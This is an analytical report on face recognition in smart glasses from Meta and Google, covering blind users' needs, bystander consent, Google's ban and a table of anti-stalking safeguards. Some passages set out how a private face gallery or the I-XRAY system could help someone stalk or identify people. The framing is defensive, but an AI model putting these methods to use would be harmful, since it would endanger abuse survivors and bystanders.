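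An independent analysis published under the name Buchodi describes the software in more detail. According to da Costa, in *Meta’s AI Glasses Companion App Hides A Complete Face Recognition System*, the software uses three models to detect a face, align it and compute a faceprint of 2,048 numbers. The app then searches a database on the phone for a similar faceprint. If it finds one, it shows the notification "Person recognized". Otherwise, it saves the faceprint and a cropped picture of the face in a private folder.

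To test the system, Buchodi added a faceprint of the philosopher Michel Foucault to the database and then showed the software a portrait of him, which it recognized. This shows that the parts worked together and that an outsider could run them even though Meta had hidden the controls. A test with one famous face cannot show how often the software would confuse two strangers. Because Buchodi supplied the faceprint, the test also does not show where Meta planned to get faceprints of other people.

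Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels replied that the findings were "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta was "not building a central face database". The code had shipped, though not as a working feature. Companies often release apps with unfinished features switched off, so the code doesn't prove that Meta had decided to launch. But when Meta said in February that it was still thinking through options, the code had already been on phones for weeks, and the company hadn't mentioned it.

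Meta removed the code the day after the report. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the feature "does not exist". Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called WIRED's reporting "shoddy" and "intellectually dishonest", and Bosworth called it "incredibly misleading".

### What Bosworth described in July

A month later, Bosworth confirmed in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Meta was considering face recognition for the glasses. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, he said that blind people's top request was "who's in the room with me?" and that they were asking about people they know, not for "a global central database of faces". He added that veterans with brain injuries had made a similar request, because they struggle to remember who they are talking to and how they know them.

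In Bosworth's design, the glasses would recognize only "somebody that you met in person with your glasses on who introduced themselves", or somebody the wearer had told the glasses to remember. The device would encrypt the faces it stored, and the feature would work only while the wearer had the glasses on. Thompson checked that it wouldn't identify an unknown person.

Bosworth didn't present this as a tool only for disabled people. "You'd use it," he told Thompson. "I'd use it." He described going to parties and meeting people whose names he should know, a situation Meta calls "the cocktail party problem".

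Social Media Today calls Meta's June denial "blatantly untrue." That is a fair description of the statement that the feature didn't exist, at least if Meta meant the software, but it is less fair to Daniels, who acknowledged in June that the company was exploring the idea.

### Who would be enrolled, and what would happen to everyone else

The design in the code and the one Bosworth described are probably stages of the same project. Both involve people the wearer has met and a gallery on the wearer's device, unlike the option of recognizing anyone with a public account.

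| | Options reported in February | Code found in June | Bosworth's description in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is enrolled | People known through a Meta service, or people with public accounts | Apparently "the people you met" | People the wearer has met in person |
| Who enrolls them | Probably Meta, through their accounts | Unclear | The wearer, by command or perhaps automatically after an introduction |
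| Source of the saved faceprints | Probably their photos on Meta's services | Unclear | The wearer's glasses, during the meeting |
| Where the gallery is | Unclear | Database on the phone | Encrypted on the wearer's device |
| Strangers' faces | Unclear | Cropped picture and faceprint saved in a folder | Not explained |

Bosworth's requirement that people meet in person partly addresses the senators' question about uploaded pictures. If the glasses accept only faces captured when people meet, a wearer can't load somebody's portrait from the web. But a wearer might still be able to point the glasses at a portrait on a screen, if the software can't tell it from a living person.

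In his description, a person could be enrolled without consenting. A man who says "Hi, I'm David" hasn't agreed to let a device keep his faceprint, and may not realize that the glasses can make one. David doesn't even have to introduce himself if the wearer can say, "okay, this is David, remember this person". He may hear the command, but the glasses may already be saving his face by then. OrCam's long enrollment procedure gives the person being enrolled much more notice. The wearer could ask "May I save your face, David?" in about two seconds, and Meta could require an audible yes before the glasses save anything.

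The gallery might also grow much larger than one of close friends. Suppose a sighted journalist meets five new people every day and saves them all. After a year the gallery would hold 1,825 people. With 500 strangers a day and a false match rate of one in a million, as in the earlier example, the glasses would give about one wrong name a day. A blind user with 50 saved friends would get one every 40 days. The feature would therefore work better for the people Bosworth mentioned first than for the partygoers he mentioned later, unless the software used a stricter threshold for large galleries.

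The folder of unrecognized faces matters most for bystanders, because the software Buchodi examined kept strangers' faceprints when it found no match. Da Costa writes that it stored them permanently, but his evidence is that the folder survived a restart of the device, as ordinary saved files do. Meta might have planned to delete the faceprints after an hour or a week.

Keeping strangers' faces has a plausible harmless purpose. A blind woman might talk to someone for ten minutes, learn his name only at the end, and want to save his face then. The software could do this if it had kept his face from the start of the conversation. But it would need only the faces of people she had just talked to, and only for a short time. A folder that kept everyone would grow quickly but still fit easily on a phone. If each of the 2,048 numbers in a faceprint takes four bytes, a faceprint takes about 8 kilobytes,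 and a year of 500 strangers a day comes to about 1.5 gigabytes, not counting the cropped pictures. Anyone with access to the folder could check whether a particular person had ever been in front of the glasses.

Meta has repeatedly denied that it is building a central database. This could be true even if each wearer's phone kept its own folder of faces, so bystanders can't tell from the denial whether their face is in such a folder.

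### The lawsuit, the Texas inquiry and the second letter from senators

The plaintiffs in a proposed class action allege that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photographs without appropriate consent to develop its ability to identify people, according to Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections*. They haven't proved this. Meta says it has explored face recognition but hasn't shipped such a feature, and again denies building a central database.

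That denial doesn't fully answer the allegation, because a model trained on people's photographs can work without a database of those people. If the plaintiffs are right, a wearer could get permission from every friend and still be using a model that Meta trained on other people's photographs without asking them. The attorney general of Texas has also investigated the glasses over biometric privacy.

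Markey and Wyden wrote to Meta again on 29 October. Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* summarizes their new questions, which concern glasses already on sale. They asked about accidental camera activation, tampering with the recording light, whether the glasses blur faces when a wearer asks the AI a question, and when employees or contractors can see the pictures. They also asked whether Meta had examined the effects on human rights before it released the glasses. Engadget mentions no question about NameTag, so the senators seem to have shifted their attention from a planned feature to existing ones.

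Meta had until 25 November to reply, according to Biometric Update, or until Thanksgiving, a day later, according to Engadget. It doesn't appear to have published an answer by early December. The closest thing to a current position is in privacy information that the company released in Hong Kong in November. According to am730's *Meta智能眼鏡及Meta AI安全保障機制 防偷拍及保護私隱措施*, a local news report on that information, Meta neither offers nor is developing a way to identify strangers through its glasses. Taken literally, this rules out recognizing people from public Instagram accounts, but it doesn't rule out anything that Bosworth described.

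### Do blind people want this from Meta?

Bosworth's claim about blind people's top request is impossible to check because Meta hasn't published the requests. But blind participants in the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues also wanted help recognizing people they knew.

Blind people can already get recognition of known faces from Seeing AI, OrCam or Envision, but OrCam's MyEye is expensive and a phone is awkward to hold up at a party. Someone who already wears Meta's glasses would probably pay little or nothing more to have them recognize friends.

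The two main organizations of blind people in the United States haven't taken a position, at least not through their conventions. None of the 16 resolutions that the National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed on 7 July is about face recognition or smart glasses. The American Council of the Blind's *2026 Resolutions* (2026) includes nothing on either topic, but its numbering starts at 03, so the list may be incomplete.

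Both organizations criticize technology companies by name. The Federation passed resolutions about Microsoft's Outlook and the security service hCaptcha, and the Council passed one about Amazon's telephone line for disabled customers. Members could have proposed one about NameTag too. The absence of such a resolution might mean that members disagree with each other, or just that they prefer to deal with existing products at conventions. It doesn't support Meta's statements about what "the blind community" wants, or any claim by opponents that blind people are on their side.

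Blind people disagree about how much they want to hear about others. At its July convention, the Council voted down a proposal that called speakers' detailed descriptions of their own appearance, such as their clothes and hair, a distraction from more useful information. The vote did not address names.

### Can an opt-out protect a bystander?

The coalition's claim that opt-outs can't solve the problem has a sound technical basis, though the April letter doesn't explain it. If a woman asks Meta never to recognize her, the glasses must compute her faceprint and compare it with those of everyone who has opted out to determine that she is one of them. She would therefore have to give Meta her faceprint to avoid recognition, and every pair of glasses would still scan her. A setting like Facebook's could keep account holders out of a gallery built from accounts, but it would do nothing for people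 without accounts.

The claim is much weaker against Bosworth's design. If no wearer has saved the woman, the glasses can't name her, so she needs no opt-out. The coalition wrote its letter in April, three months before Bosworth's interview, when the reported options still included recognizing people with public accounts. Its main examples fit that option, and include a subway rider who looks up a seatmate's name and address, protesters who identify patients outside a clinic, and activists who recognize executives in the street. A gallery of acquaintances would be of little use in any of these cases.

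The glasses would still scan bystanders without their consent, and wearers could still save acquaintances who had not agreed. Being scanned harms a bystander less than being named if the device erases the faceprint at once, but more if the device stores it in a folder. Acquaintances who want to be deleted would still have to ask the wearer, which is most dangerous for those with reason to fear the wearer.

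The coalition could also reply that Meta might change the design after people have accepted it, as Facebook and Microsoft both did when they added new uses for saved faces. Meta is especially tempted because it already holds photographs and profiles of much of the population, so it could expand a private gallery to public accounts more easily than OrCam could. This risk is a good reason to ask for commitments that outsiders can verify, such as inspection of each new version of the app, but it doesn't show that a gallery on the wearer's own phone is harmful in itself.

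Meta has its own version of the argument that other products can already identify people. In 2024, two Harvard students identified strangers on the Boston subway using Ray-Ban Meta glasses and the face search service PimEyes, without NameTag. Refusing blind people a gallery of friends' faces wouldn't have stopped the students. But few wearers would assemble such a system themselves, and a built-in feature would reach people who would never have looked for one. EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of glasses with Meta's technology in 2025.

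### Disability as a justification

Some disabled people and their advocates suspect that Meta uses disabled people to make its glasses acceptable. Ariana Aboulafia, who leads disability work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, told Mother Jones that certain companies have used accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for tools that threaten privacy and security, and that those threats affect disabled people too. She was talking about smart glasses in general, but her comment fits the May 2025 plan to introduce NameTag at a conference for the blind before offering it to the general public.

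Rebecca Monteleone, a professor of disability studies at the University of Toledo, worries that politicians will find it harder to restrict a product if people assume it must do some social good because it helps disabled users. Ashley Shew of Virginia Tech says Meta has a commercial interest in selling to disabled people, because they may come to rely on glasses that others treat as a gadget and because such sales improve a company's image.

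Noah Currier takes the opposite view. He is quadriplegic and runs the Oscar Mike Foundation, whose team has worked with Meta on new versions of the glasses for about three years. He says Meta brought in veterans with spinal injuries, memory loss and low vision early enough to influence the hardware, and he considers the process responsible. He also says he isn't much interested in what privacy policy should be, and that for him the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. As a partner of Meta, Currier isn't neutral, but he knows more about how it develops the glasses than most of its critics do.

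Mark Friedman, founder of My Tech for All, expects the technology both to benefit people greatly and to harm people. In July, Meta announced $2 million in grants for 30 organizations to test uses of its glasses, an average of about $67,000 each. Friedman notes that many disability groups are short of money, but he doesn't think Meta is buying their support. He hopes groups that get to know the glasses will be able to warn about privacy risks.

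Disabled people have particular reasons to fear cameras. Insurers hire private investigators to watch people who claim disability benefits, and employers' monitoring software affects disabled workers more than others. Nursing home residents with cognitive disabilities may not understand that a visitor's glasses contain a camera. A blind man who wants his glasses to recognize his friends could still object to an insurer's investigator wearing glasses that recognize him.

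The same month Bosworth spoke of blind people's top request, the National Federation of the Blind demanded that Meta fix long-standing problems with Facebook. Meta had closed a simple mobile version of the site in November 2024, citing security, and blind users had found the alternatives inconsistent. The Federation acknowledged that Meta usually responds well to reports of defects but said repairs take too long. The complaint bears on Meta's sincerity because blind people have formally asked for these repairs, which would bring Meta less publicity than new glasses.

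A company can have a commercial motive and still meet a real need, so none of this shows that the wish to recognize friends is a pretext. Selling to everyone also helps blind buyers, because mass production helps keep the price far below that of a MyEye Pro. But that advantage comes from the hardware, so Meta could sell the same glasses to everyone and make face recognition available only to people who need it.

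### Would a release only to verified blind users answer the objections?

Such a release would answer the objection about scale. Enabling the feature only on the 100,000 or so donated pairs would limit it to the equivalent of about 1.4 percent of one year's sales. Bystanders would probably also be more willing to accept it, judging by Lee and colleagues' surveys.

The coalition's wording leaves some doubt about whether it would object to a small assistive release. It describes the "red line" as putting face recognition into "broadly available consumer products", which such a release would not do. But its demands are stricter and rule out the feature on any Meta device, with no exception for disabled users. The letter never mentions blind people, so the signatories may not have considered assistive use.

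Verification would not protect the people a blind wearer enrolls. David would have no more say than before, and a blind person can misuse a saved face just as a sighted person can. Verification also would not change what the glasses do with strangers' faces. Meta would still have to ask the enrolled person for consent and erase unmatched faceprints, whoever wears the glasses.

Someone also has to decide who qualifies. Bosworth mentioned veterans with brain injuries and older people, who might need the feature as much as blind people do. Admitting everyone with a poor memory for faces would barely restrict access, since the problem in his cocktail party example is common. But if users had to have a certificate of legal blindness, many people with low vision who can't recognize a friend across a room would be excluded.

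Proof of disability is health information, and many people wouldn't want to give it to Meta. Mother Jones lists several disputes over the company's handling of such data, including a California jury's 2025 finding that it had improperly collected information from users of a period-tracking app. An organization such as Lighthouse Guild could check applicants instead and tell Meta only whether each one qualifies. Applicants wouldn't have to show Meta any medical records, but the company would still learn which accounts belong to people with a qualifying disability.

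The restriction would also have to work technically. Buchodi ran the dormant software in an app that anybody could download, so hiding a button from other users isn't enough. Meta would need to keep the models off their phones. It would also have to prevent a sighted relative or thief from using a blind person's glasses, perhaps by asking for the owner's phone passcode each time the feature starts.

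Critics would have good reason to suspect that a limited release was only a first step, since Meta's staff had planned in 2025 to offer the feature to blind users and then to the general public. Meta could reduce that suspicion by publicly promising not to extend the feature to other customers for a fixed number of years. But Bosworth's remark that he would use it himself makes such a promise seem unlikely.

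## Google's glasses: description for blind wearers with face recognition banned

Google is about to sell camera glasses that can describe a blind wearer's surroundings, but it bans apps from using the camera to recognize faces. The ban seems to cover even an app that would recognize only a few friends who have all agreed. Meta has developed face recognition for its own glasses and might still release it as NameTag.

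*Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026) presented the first frames in May. Google developed the glasses with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. Pre-orders opened on 12 November, and sales start on 10 December in the United States and South Korea. The cheapest pair costs $395, close to the price of Meta's Ray-Bans.

### What a blind wearer gets

The wearer taps the frame or says "Hey Gemini" to talk to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini-Powered Smartglasses With Strict Privacy Features To Stop Misuse* (2026) describes Guided Vision, a feature that gives blind and low-vision wearers spoken descriptions as part of a conversation. It can also read small print and find everyday items.

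Wearers can get human help through Aira Explorer, an app that streams the camera's view to a professionally trained interpreter, who does much the same job as a Be My Eyes volunteer. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, Google had worked with Aira before on an AI assistant for blind people.

At the party, Guided Vision could probably tell the blind guest that a woman in a green jacket is by the window, but probably not whether she is smiling, because Google covers faces before Gemini receives the picture. An Aira interpreter may be able to tell him that, since Google has described covering faces only for Gemini. But the interpreter, like a Be My Eyes volunteer, wouldn't know that she is his friend Anna.

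### How a picture reaches Gemini

Gemini is supposed to use the camera only when the wearer wants it to. *I asked Google how they're going to overcome the 'pervert glasses' backlash* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the reporter had to explicitly tell Gemini a couple of times to look. Google designed it this way so that the glasses don't start streaming by accident.

The glasses then send the video to the wearer's phone. Google told the news site 9to5Google that software on the phone redacts the faces, and Juston Payne, who leads Google's work on glasses and headsets, says this happens before the video reaches the Gemini app. The phone sends the video to Google's servers only after that. Tom's Guide, citing an executive at the chipmaker Qualcomm, reports that the redaction runs directly on a chip, but doesn't specify whether the chip is in the phone or the glasses.

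The software can cover people's faces without distinguishing friends from strangers. According to elbalad.news, an Arabic-language site relaying a report by PhoneArena, it also covers the wearer's own face in a mirror. A blind woman who wants to know whether she has lipstick on her chin would therefore need to ask a person.

Google says it deletes the pictures immediately after processing and doesn't keep them in the wearer's Gemini history. It also promises not to use them for advertising or to train AI, and Payne says human raters can't look at them. People who wear Meta's glasses have to turn on a setting to get similar protections.

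Meta had also promised to cover faces, but Consumentenbond's investigators then found sharp faces reaching its servers, so Google's claims need the same kind of test. Help Net Security's *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (2026) describes the redaction as a design intention and advises readers to test it before using the glasses near sensitive material. Biometric Update notes that nobody has verified whether unredacted pictures remain for a time in the phone's memory or in diagnostic systems.

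The redaction doesn't apply to photos and videos that wearers take for themselves. Calli Schroeder of the privacy group EPIC told Reuters (2026) she was glad Google wouldn't automatically use such footage for training, but said a stranger could still have footage of her child on their phone.

### A light that stays off for descriptions

A light on the front of the glasses comes on when the wearer takes a photo or records a video. Sensors should stop the camera if someone covers the light with a finger or tape, or tampers with the hardware. Payne expects people to find ways around this and Google to keep blocking them. Google's terms forbid recording people without permission, and the company can disable the glasses of wearers who break them. It also bans advertisements for light covers.

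As with Meta's glasses, the light stays off when the wearer asks about the scene, which on Google's glasses means asking Gemini. This matters less with Google's glasses if the redaction works, because Google's servers then receive no faces. But the other guests can't tell from the glasses whether the redaction works, or even whether the camera is on.

This design conflicts with the European Data Protection Board's advice that a light should signal AI use. The conflict has little practical effect for now, because the glasses require a US or South Korean account.

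Android Authority reports that Google requires two lights on all glasses that run its software, one facing the wearer and one for bystanders. A totally blind wearer can't see the inner light. eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* cites a 2025 study in which purely visual signals got low ratings for usefulness to bystanders with limited vision. The study had only eight people in a focus group and seven in a separate evaluation.

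### What the ban covers

The exact wording of the ban determines whether a blind wearer may use a gallery of friends' faces. Engadget's *Google really needs you to know it cares about smart glasses privacy* quotes Google as prohibiting apps from using the camera for "real-time facial identification". Biometric Update gives a longer list of prohibited uses for Android XR, Google's operating system for glasses and headsets, including facial recognition, biometric identification and real-time identification of bystanders. Reuters reports that the glasses will bar "facial recognition of bystanders". As of 30 November, Google's public timeline of changes to its app store rules had no entry on glasses or face recognition.

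Google had a similar rule for Google Glass, its first smart glasses. In June 2013, The Next Web reported that Google would not approve face recognition apps "at this time". Google's full rule barred developers from using the camera or microphone to look up and immediately present information identifying "anyone other than the user". It had no exception for disabled users or for people who had agreed to be identified. Yet Envision later sold software for Google Glass that named friends the user had saved. This may have been possible because the rule covered only apps built with two sets of developer tools.

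Meta's (2026) acceptable use policy for outside developers, updated on 22 September, forbids using the sensors on Meta's glasses to identify people by face or voice, but allows exceptions for specific uses, "including accessibility apps", that the company approves in advance.

| Rule | May an app name an enrolled friend live? | May it name the friend in a saved photo? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's, as Biometric Update lists it | No | Probably not |
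| Google's, as Engadget quotes it | No | Perhaps |
| Google's, as Reuters reports it | Perhaps, if an enrolled friend isn't a "bystander" | Perhaps |
| Google Glass, 2013 | No | Unclear |
| Meta's, September 2026 | Only with Meta's approval | Only with Meta's approval |

### Could Seeing AI run on these glasses?

Suppose Microsoft wants Seeing AI to use the glasses' camera to name friends from a gallery on the phone, and all the friends have agreed. Under Google's rule as Engadget quotes it, this would still be real-time facial identification, because the app would use a live picture of a face to find a name, with or without the friend's consent. Payne told Engadget that there are some uses "we're just blanket cutting off", which suggests that Google doesn't intend to judge each gallery separately.

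Reuters's wording could allow the app, because a friend who posed for three photos isn't a bystander in the usual sense, and a stranger whom the app scans but can't match stays unidentified. But Reuters was summarizing the rule for general readers, so a developer would be unwise to rely on its exact wording. Google would most likely reject the app, or require Microsoft to remove the names but let it keep the other functions.

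A slower method might comply. The blind guest could take an ordinary photo with the glasses and later have Seeing AI describe it on his phone. The description can include the names of saved people. This isn't real-time, and the app itself wouldn't use the glasses' camera. It would also give bystanders more notice than Guided Vision does, because the light comes on for a photo. But the guest would have to get out his phone, and Anna might have left the window by then.

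He could also point the phone's own camera at people, since the reported ban concerns the camera on the glasses.

If the guest sent a picture of Anna to a human interpreter at Aira, the interpreter could look for her in the video. Google's rule prohibits apps from identifying faces, but it isn't clear whether it also prohibits a person from identifying them through an app.

### What would stop an app from matching faces

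An app needs the wearer's permission to use the camera on the glasses, even if it already has permission to use the phone's camera. Google's *Request hardware permissions for audio glasses and display glasses* explains that the request appears on the phone and states that it is for the glasses. The request covers only the wearer's consent, not that of the people in front of the camera.

Google's *AI in your app* advises developers to design for "Consent First". Apps should wait for an explicit trigger, such as a gesture, before they turn on the sensors, and should discard data after processing it. This is good advice, but it doesn't include asking bystanders for consent.

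Once the wearer agrees, an app can take pictures with Android's standard camera tools. For computer vision (software that analyzes images), Google's *Use a projected context to access hardware on audio glasses* recommends taking ten pictures a second at 640 by 480 pixels. Its sample code for photos requests 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The guide doesn't mention face redaction or a block on face matching.

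The larger size would make recognition much easier. Assuming the wide-angle camera covers 100 degrees from side to side, a face two meters away would be about 20 pixels wide in the smaller picture and 60 in the larger one. In the tests by Pangelinan and colleagues, a system with a fixed threshold recognized almost no one at 14 pixels. An app using the recommended setting might have difficulty recognizing a friend across a table, but its developer could request larger pictures.

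Biometric Update concludes that Google's documentation describes no control in the operating system that stops an approved app from matching faces, and doesn't show that the redaction covers other companies' apps. Such an app might still be blocked, because Google may have checks it hasn't described. Payne mentions "multiple approval layers" for apps that request camera access.

Those layers may not apply to apps from outside Google's store. Since 30 September, Google has required apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to come from registered developers whose identity it has verified, but the glasses will go on sale only in the US and South Korea. Verification also doesn't check what an app does with a face, only who made it. Engadget says a face recognition app could appear in Apple's store, since the glasses work with iPhones, but Biometric Update notes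 that nobody has established whether outside apps can access the glasses' camera through an iPhone.

The ban may therefore work best against developers who pose the least risk. Microsoft would follow it, as would a small firm that depends on Google's store. Someone determined to identify strangers might write their own app, as the two Harvard students did with Meta's glasses.

Apple doesn't appear to have published a rule on face recognition in smart glasses. Its closest precedent is the Vision Pro headset, whose camera images were available only to business apps when Road to VR published *Google Confirms Android XR Allows Passthrough Camera Access*. Withholding images is much harder to get around than a rule about their use, but it also prevents outside developers from offering blind people an app that describes what the cameras see.

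### The blind wearer's loss and the bystander's gain

Gemini can't tell the wearer the names of friends or describe the expressions and eye contact that a sighted guest would notice. Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that most of those friends would be willing to let a device name them.

Bystanders gain a great deal from a ban on looking up strangers but less from a ban on private galleries of saved faces, because a device with 50 saved friends can't correctly name a stranger anyway. For strangers, the gallery ban only stops the device from making a faceprint that a well-designed device would erase at once. It helps acquaintances more, since a wearer could otherwise save their faces without asking. It also means Google doesn't have to decide which users obtained their friends' consent.

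Google could tell blind wearers people's names without sending anyone's face to Gemini if the phone ran a separate face matcher before covering the faces. But the phone would then have to compute strangers' faceprints too, which it doesn't need to do just to cover faces.

*Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (2026) presents a prototype called SITARA, which blurs each face as the camera captures it and restores it only if the person consents. *See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders about a similar system that hides faces by default. With glasses that worked this way, Anna could let Gemini describe her smile while the strangers beside her stayed blurred. She could perhaps send her name with her permission, so the glasses could name her without her faceprint. She would need a device to do this, and she would have to notice the request during a party.

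For now, blind buyers can still choose a specialist product that names people they know, and Google's ban protects only people in front of Google's glasses. Meta's glasses made up 81.3 percent of AI glasses shipments in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Reuters. But Payne told Tom's Guide that Google wants to set a standard for other companies to meet. If they copied the ban without an accessibility exception like Meta's, blind people could lose the chance to get face recognition in inexpensive, mass-market glasses.

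## How saved faces can be used to stalk someone, and designs that resist it

Google's ban covers galleries of friends as well as tools for identifying strangers, although the two carry different risks. A gallery can't identify strangers, but a stalker is often looking for one person whose name he already knows, and he needs only that person's face saved. The coalition against NameTag listed survivors of domestic violence among the people at special risk, and a private gallery could endanger them too.

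A very small gallery also produces fewer false matches. In the earlier example, a gallery of 50 friends produced a wrong name about every 40 days. Under the same assumptions, a man who enrolled only his former partner would get a false alarm about every 2,000 days (five and a half years). A false alarm could be dangerous too, since he might follow a woman who looks like her.

### What a saved face could give a stalker

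Nobody appears to have documented a case of stalking that used faces saved in Seeing AI, MyEye or Envision, but it's easy to see how one could happen.

A man whose partner has left him could save her face on the device using photographs they took together. If he can see, he would recognize her without it when he looked straight at her, but the device would also check every face in a crowd, including those he hadn't looked at. If he is blind, it would alert him that she was nearby even if she kept quiet to avoid being noticed.

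A man could also secretly save the face of a woman he has seen on a bus. The device couldn't tell him her name, so he might label her "bus". It could still alert him whenever she was nearby, and after a few encounters he might work out where she lives or works.

The harm the software can cause depends partly on what it does after a match. If it only speaks a name in the wearer's ear, a stalker has to be there and listening. If it sends an alert to his phone, he can ignore the software until his target appears. If it logs the time and place of each sighting, he can learn her routine from the log later. Ordinary users might like all of these functions too, since someone who forgets names could want to know when he last met David.

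Sharing a gallery would let people who have never met the woman watch for her. This would remove the main limit on a stalker, which is that he can be in only one place at a time. If ten people loaded her face and each passed 500 strangers a day, their devices would check 5,000 faces a day and give a false alarm about every 200 days. But a blind couple might reasonably want the same function so they can share a gallery of friends.

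### I-XRAY and the dangers that enrollment removes

AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, the Harvard students who identified strangers on the subway in 2024, called their project I-XRAY. It worked without anyone's face being enrolled first. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* (2024) describes how it combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with the PimEyes face search and other tools to find a stranger's name, phone number and home address from their face. A demonstration video shows the students trying it on people without their knowledge.

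A device that recognizes only enrolled people prevents the worst of this. The man on the bus can't get the woman's name or address from her face, because his gallery contains only what he put there. But he can still use the device to recognize her later without her noticing. The restriction barely hinders a woman's former partner, who knew her name and perhaps her address before he bought the glasses.

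The remedies for I-XRAY wouldn't work against a private gallery. According to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*, PimEyes banned the students' accounts. The students kept their code private and, as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab notes, published advice on how people can get out of the databases that made I-XRAY possible. A gallery on somebody's phone isn't a public database that people can remove themselves from. Storing it there protects friends and bystanders from the company, but it also means the company can't notice misuse and close the account.

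### Abusers who already have the password

Research on abusive partners suggests that a device's ordinary features deserve as much attention as its defenses against hackers. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Most of the attacks they heard about needed only basic computer skills. Abusers guessed or demanded passwords, looked through unlocked phones, and tracked partners with functions meant for finding lost phones or meeting friends. Tracking of this kind came up in 47 accounts.

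Freed and colleagues use the term "UI-bound adversary" for someone who has the password but can do only what the normal user interface allows. They call an app "dual-use" if it has a legitimate purpose but an abuser can easily use it to spy, and a gallery of friends' faces fits that definition.

Most of the abusers in the study used whatever was already on the phone or easy to install, so if an assistive app has no alert function, many of them wouldn't get one. Some could still build their own system, as the students did, which is a common objection to safeguards. Leaving the function out also helps less if other companies sell it ready-made, which a careful design for Seeing AI can't prevent. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites a survey of online retailers that found more than 2,000 different devices someone could use to spy on a partner,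 many of them openly advertised for that purpose.

The study also shows why consenting once isn't enough. In 28 interviews and focus group accounts, participants described victims who had shared passwords while the relationship was good, to show that their partner could trust them. When the relationship turned bad, some abusers used threats to get passwords. A woman might just as willingly let her boyfriend's glasses learn her face, and he would still have her faceprint after she left. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) examines five online forums where people discussed monitoring partners and others. It describes the problem as profoundly hard to address because the attacker has physical access to the victim and, often, the victim's trust.

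Stalking by partners is common enough to affect an ordinary gallery. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a 2016–2017 US government survey in which 13.5 percent of women and 5.2 percent of men had been stalked by an intimate partner. If a blind American's 50 friends were half women and half men, and typical of the country, about five of them would have been stalked by a partner. They may have good reason to refuse enrollment, even by a trusted friend, because abusers in the New York study also got information through mutual friends who didn't know about the abuse.

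The blind wearer may be the victim. At least 16 participants said abusers had gone through a victim's device when the victim wasn't looking. An abuser who opened a blind woman's gallery of saved faces could see whom she knows, and a log would show him whom she had met that day. He could also delete a friend's face to isolate her, and she might think the friend had stopped coming.

All 39 survivors were women, most had already left the abuser, and the study predates AI glasses. Its counts show which methods came up repeatedly, but they don't measure how common each is in the population.

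### Why a phone can warn about a tracker but not about a camera

Phones already protect people against one dual-use product, the Bluetooth tracker, a small tag for finding lost keys or luggage that a stalker can hide in somebody's bag. Since 2024, iPhones and Android phones have been able to warn their owners when an unknown tracker seems to be moving with them, because Apple and Google agreed on a common way to detect the tags. Researchers had already built AirGuard to protect Android users from Apple's trackers, and *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2025) cites that project.

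These warnings are possible because a tracker has to send out a radio signal so that passing phones can report where it is. The victim's own phone can receive the same signal. If her phone keeps detecting one tag in different places while the tag's owner is elsewhere, it warns her. She can then make the tag play a sound, find it and disable it.

A face emits no such signal. The camera only receives light reflected from the face, and the matching happens on the wearer's phone, so the woman's own phone has nothing to detect. She also can't discard her face as she could a tracker hidden in her bag.

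Smart glasses exchange radio signals with the wearer's phone, but these signals show at most that the glasses are nearby, not whether face recognition is on or whose faces the wearer has saved. The test for hidden trackers, which checks whether a device is travelling with someone, wouldn't work either, because a stalker's glasses might see a woman for two seconds as she leaves a station and then stay where they are.

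Manufacturers could make glasses transmit a signal whenever they run face recognition. On a busy street, this could produce many warnings about harmless wearers. If mostly blind people used the feature, the signal would also reveal to anyone with a receiver that the wearer was probably blind. A coded signal that only enrolled people's phones can interpret would avoid both problems. A person's phone could then warn them when a device that had saved their face was nearby. But the phone of someone enrolled secretly would never have received the code, so the warning would work only if nobody could be enrolled without their phone.

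### Ten safeguards

In the table, "proposed" means that no product covered here is known to use the safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to a blind user | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live enrollment in person | Enrollment from old or downloaded pictures | A partner who once posed willingly | Can't save people before meeting them | MyEye's long procedure comes closest; a reliable check for a living face is proposed |
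| Spoken agreement | Saving an acquaintance who hasn't noticed | Agreement under threat, or another person's voice | A few seconds and some awkwardness | Proposed |
| No photo import | The easiest way to save someone who is absent | A picture of a picture | Can't use family albums | Seeing AI, according to a user's review |
| Gallery cap | Lists of hundreds of targets | Stalking of one person | May have to delete friends | MyEye, at 100 faces |
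| Expiry and renewal | Recognition years after a breakup | The time until expiry | Has to ask friends again | Proposed |
| No sighting log | A record of someone's movements | Notes the wearer makes himself | Can't check later who was there | Products seem to keep no log, but don't promise it |
| Names only on request | Watching all day without effort | A wearer who keeps asking | Misses friends who pass quietly | MyEye, as an optional mode |
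| Immediate deletion of unmatched faces | Searching past footage for a new target | People already enrolled | Can't save someone after a conversation | Facebook's research prototype discarded pictures; products give no clear guarantee |
| Notice to the enrolled person | Hidden use after an honest enrollment | Secret enrollment | May reveal where the wearer is | PeopleLens's light, in research |
| Revocation by the enrolled person | Use after consent ends | Copies and altered software | May lose a name without knowing why | Facebook's setting until 2021; proposed for private galleries |

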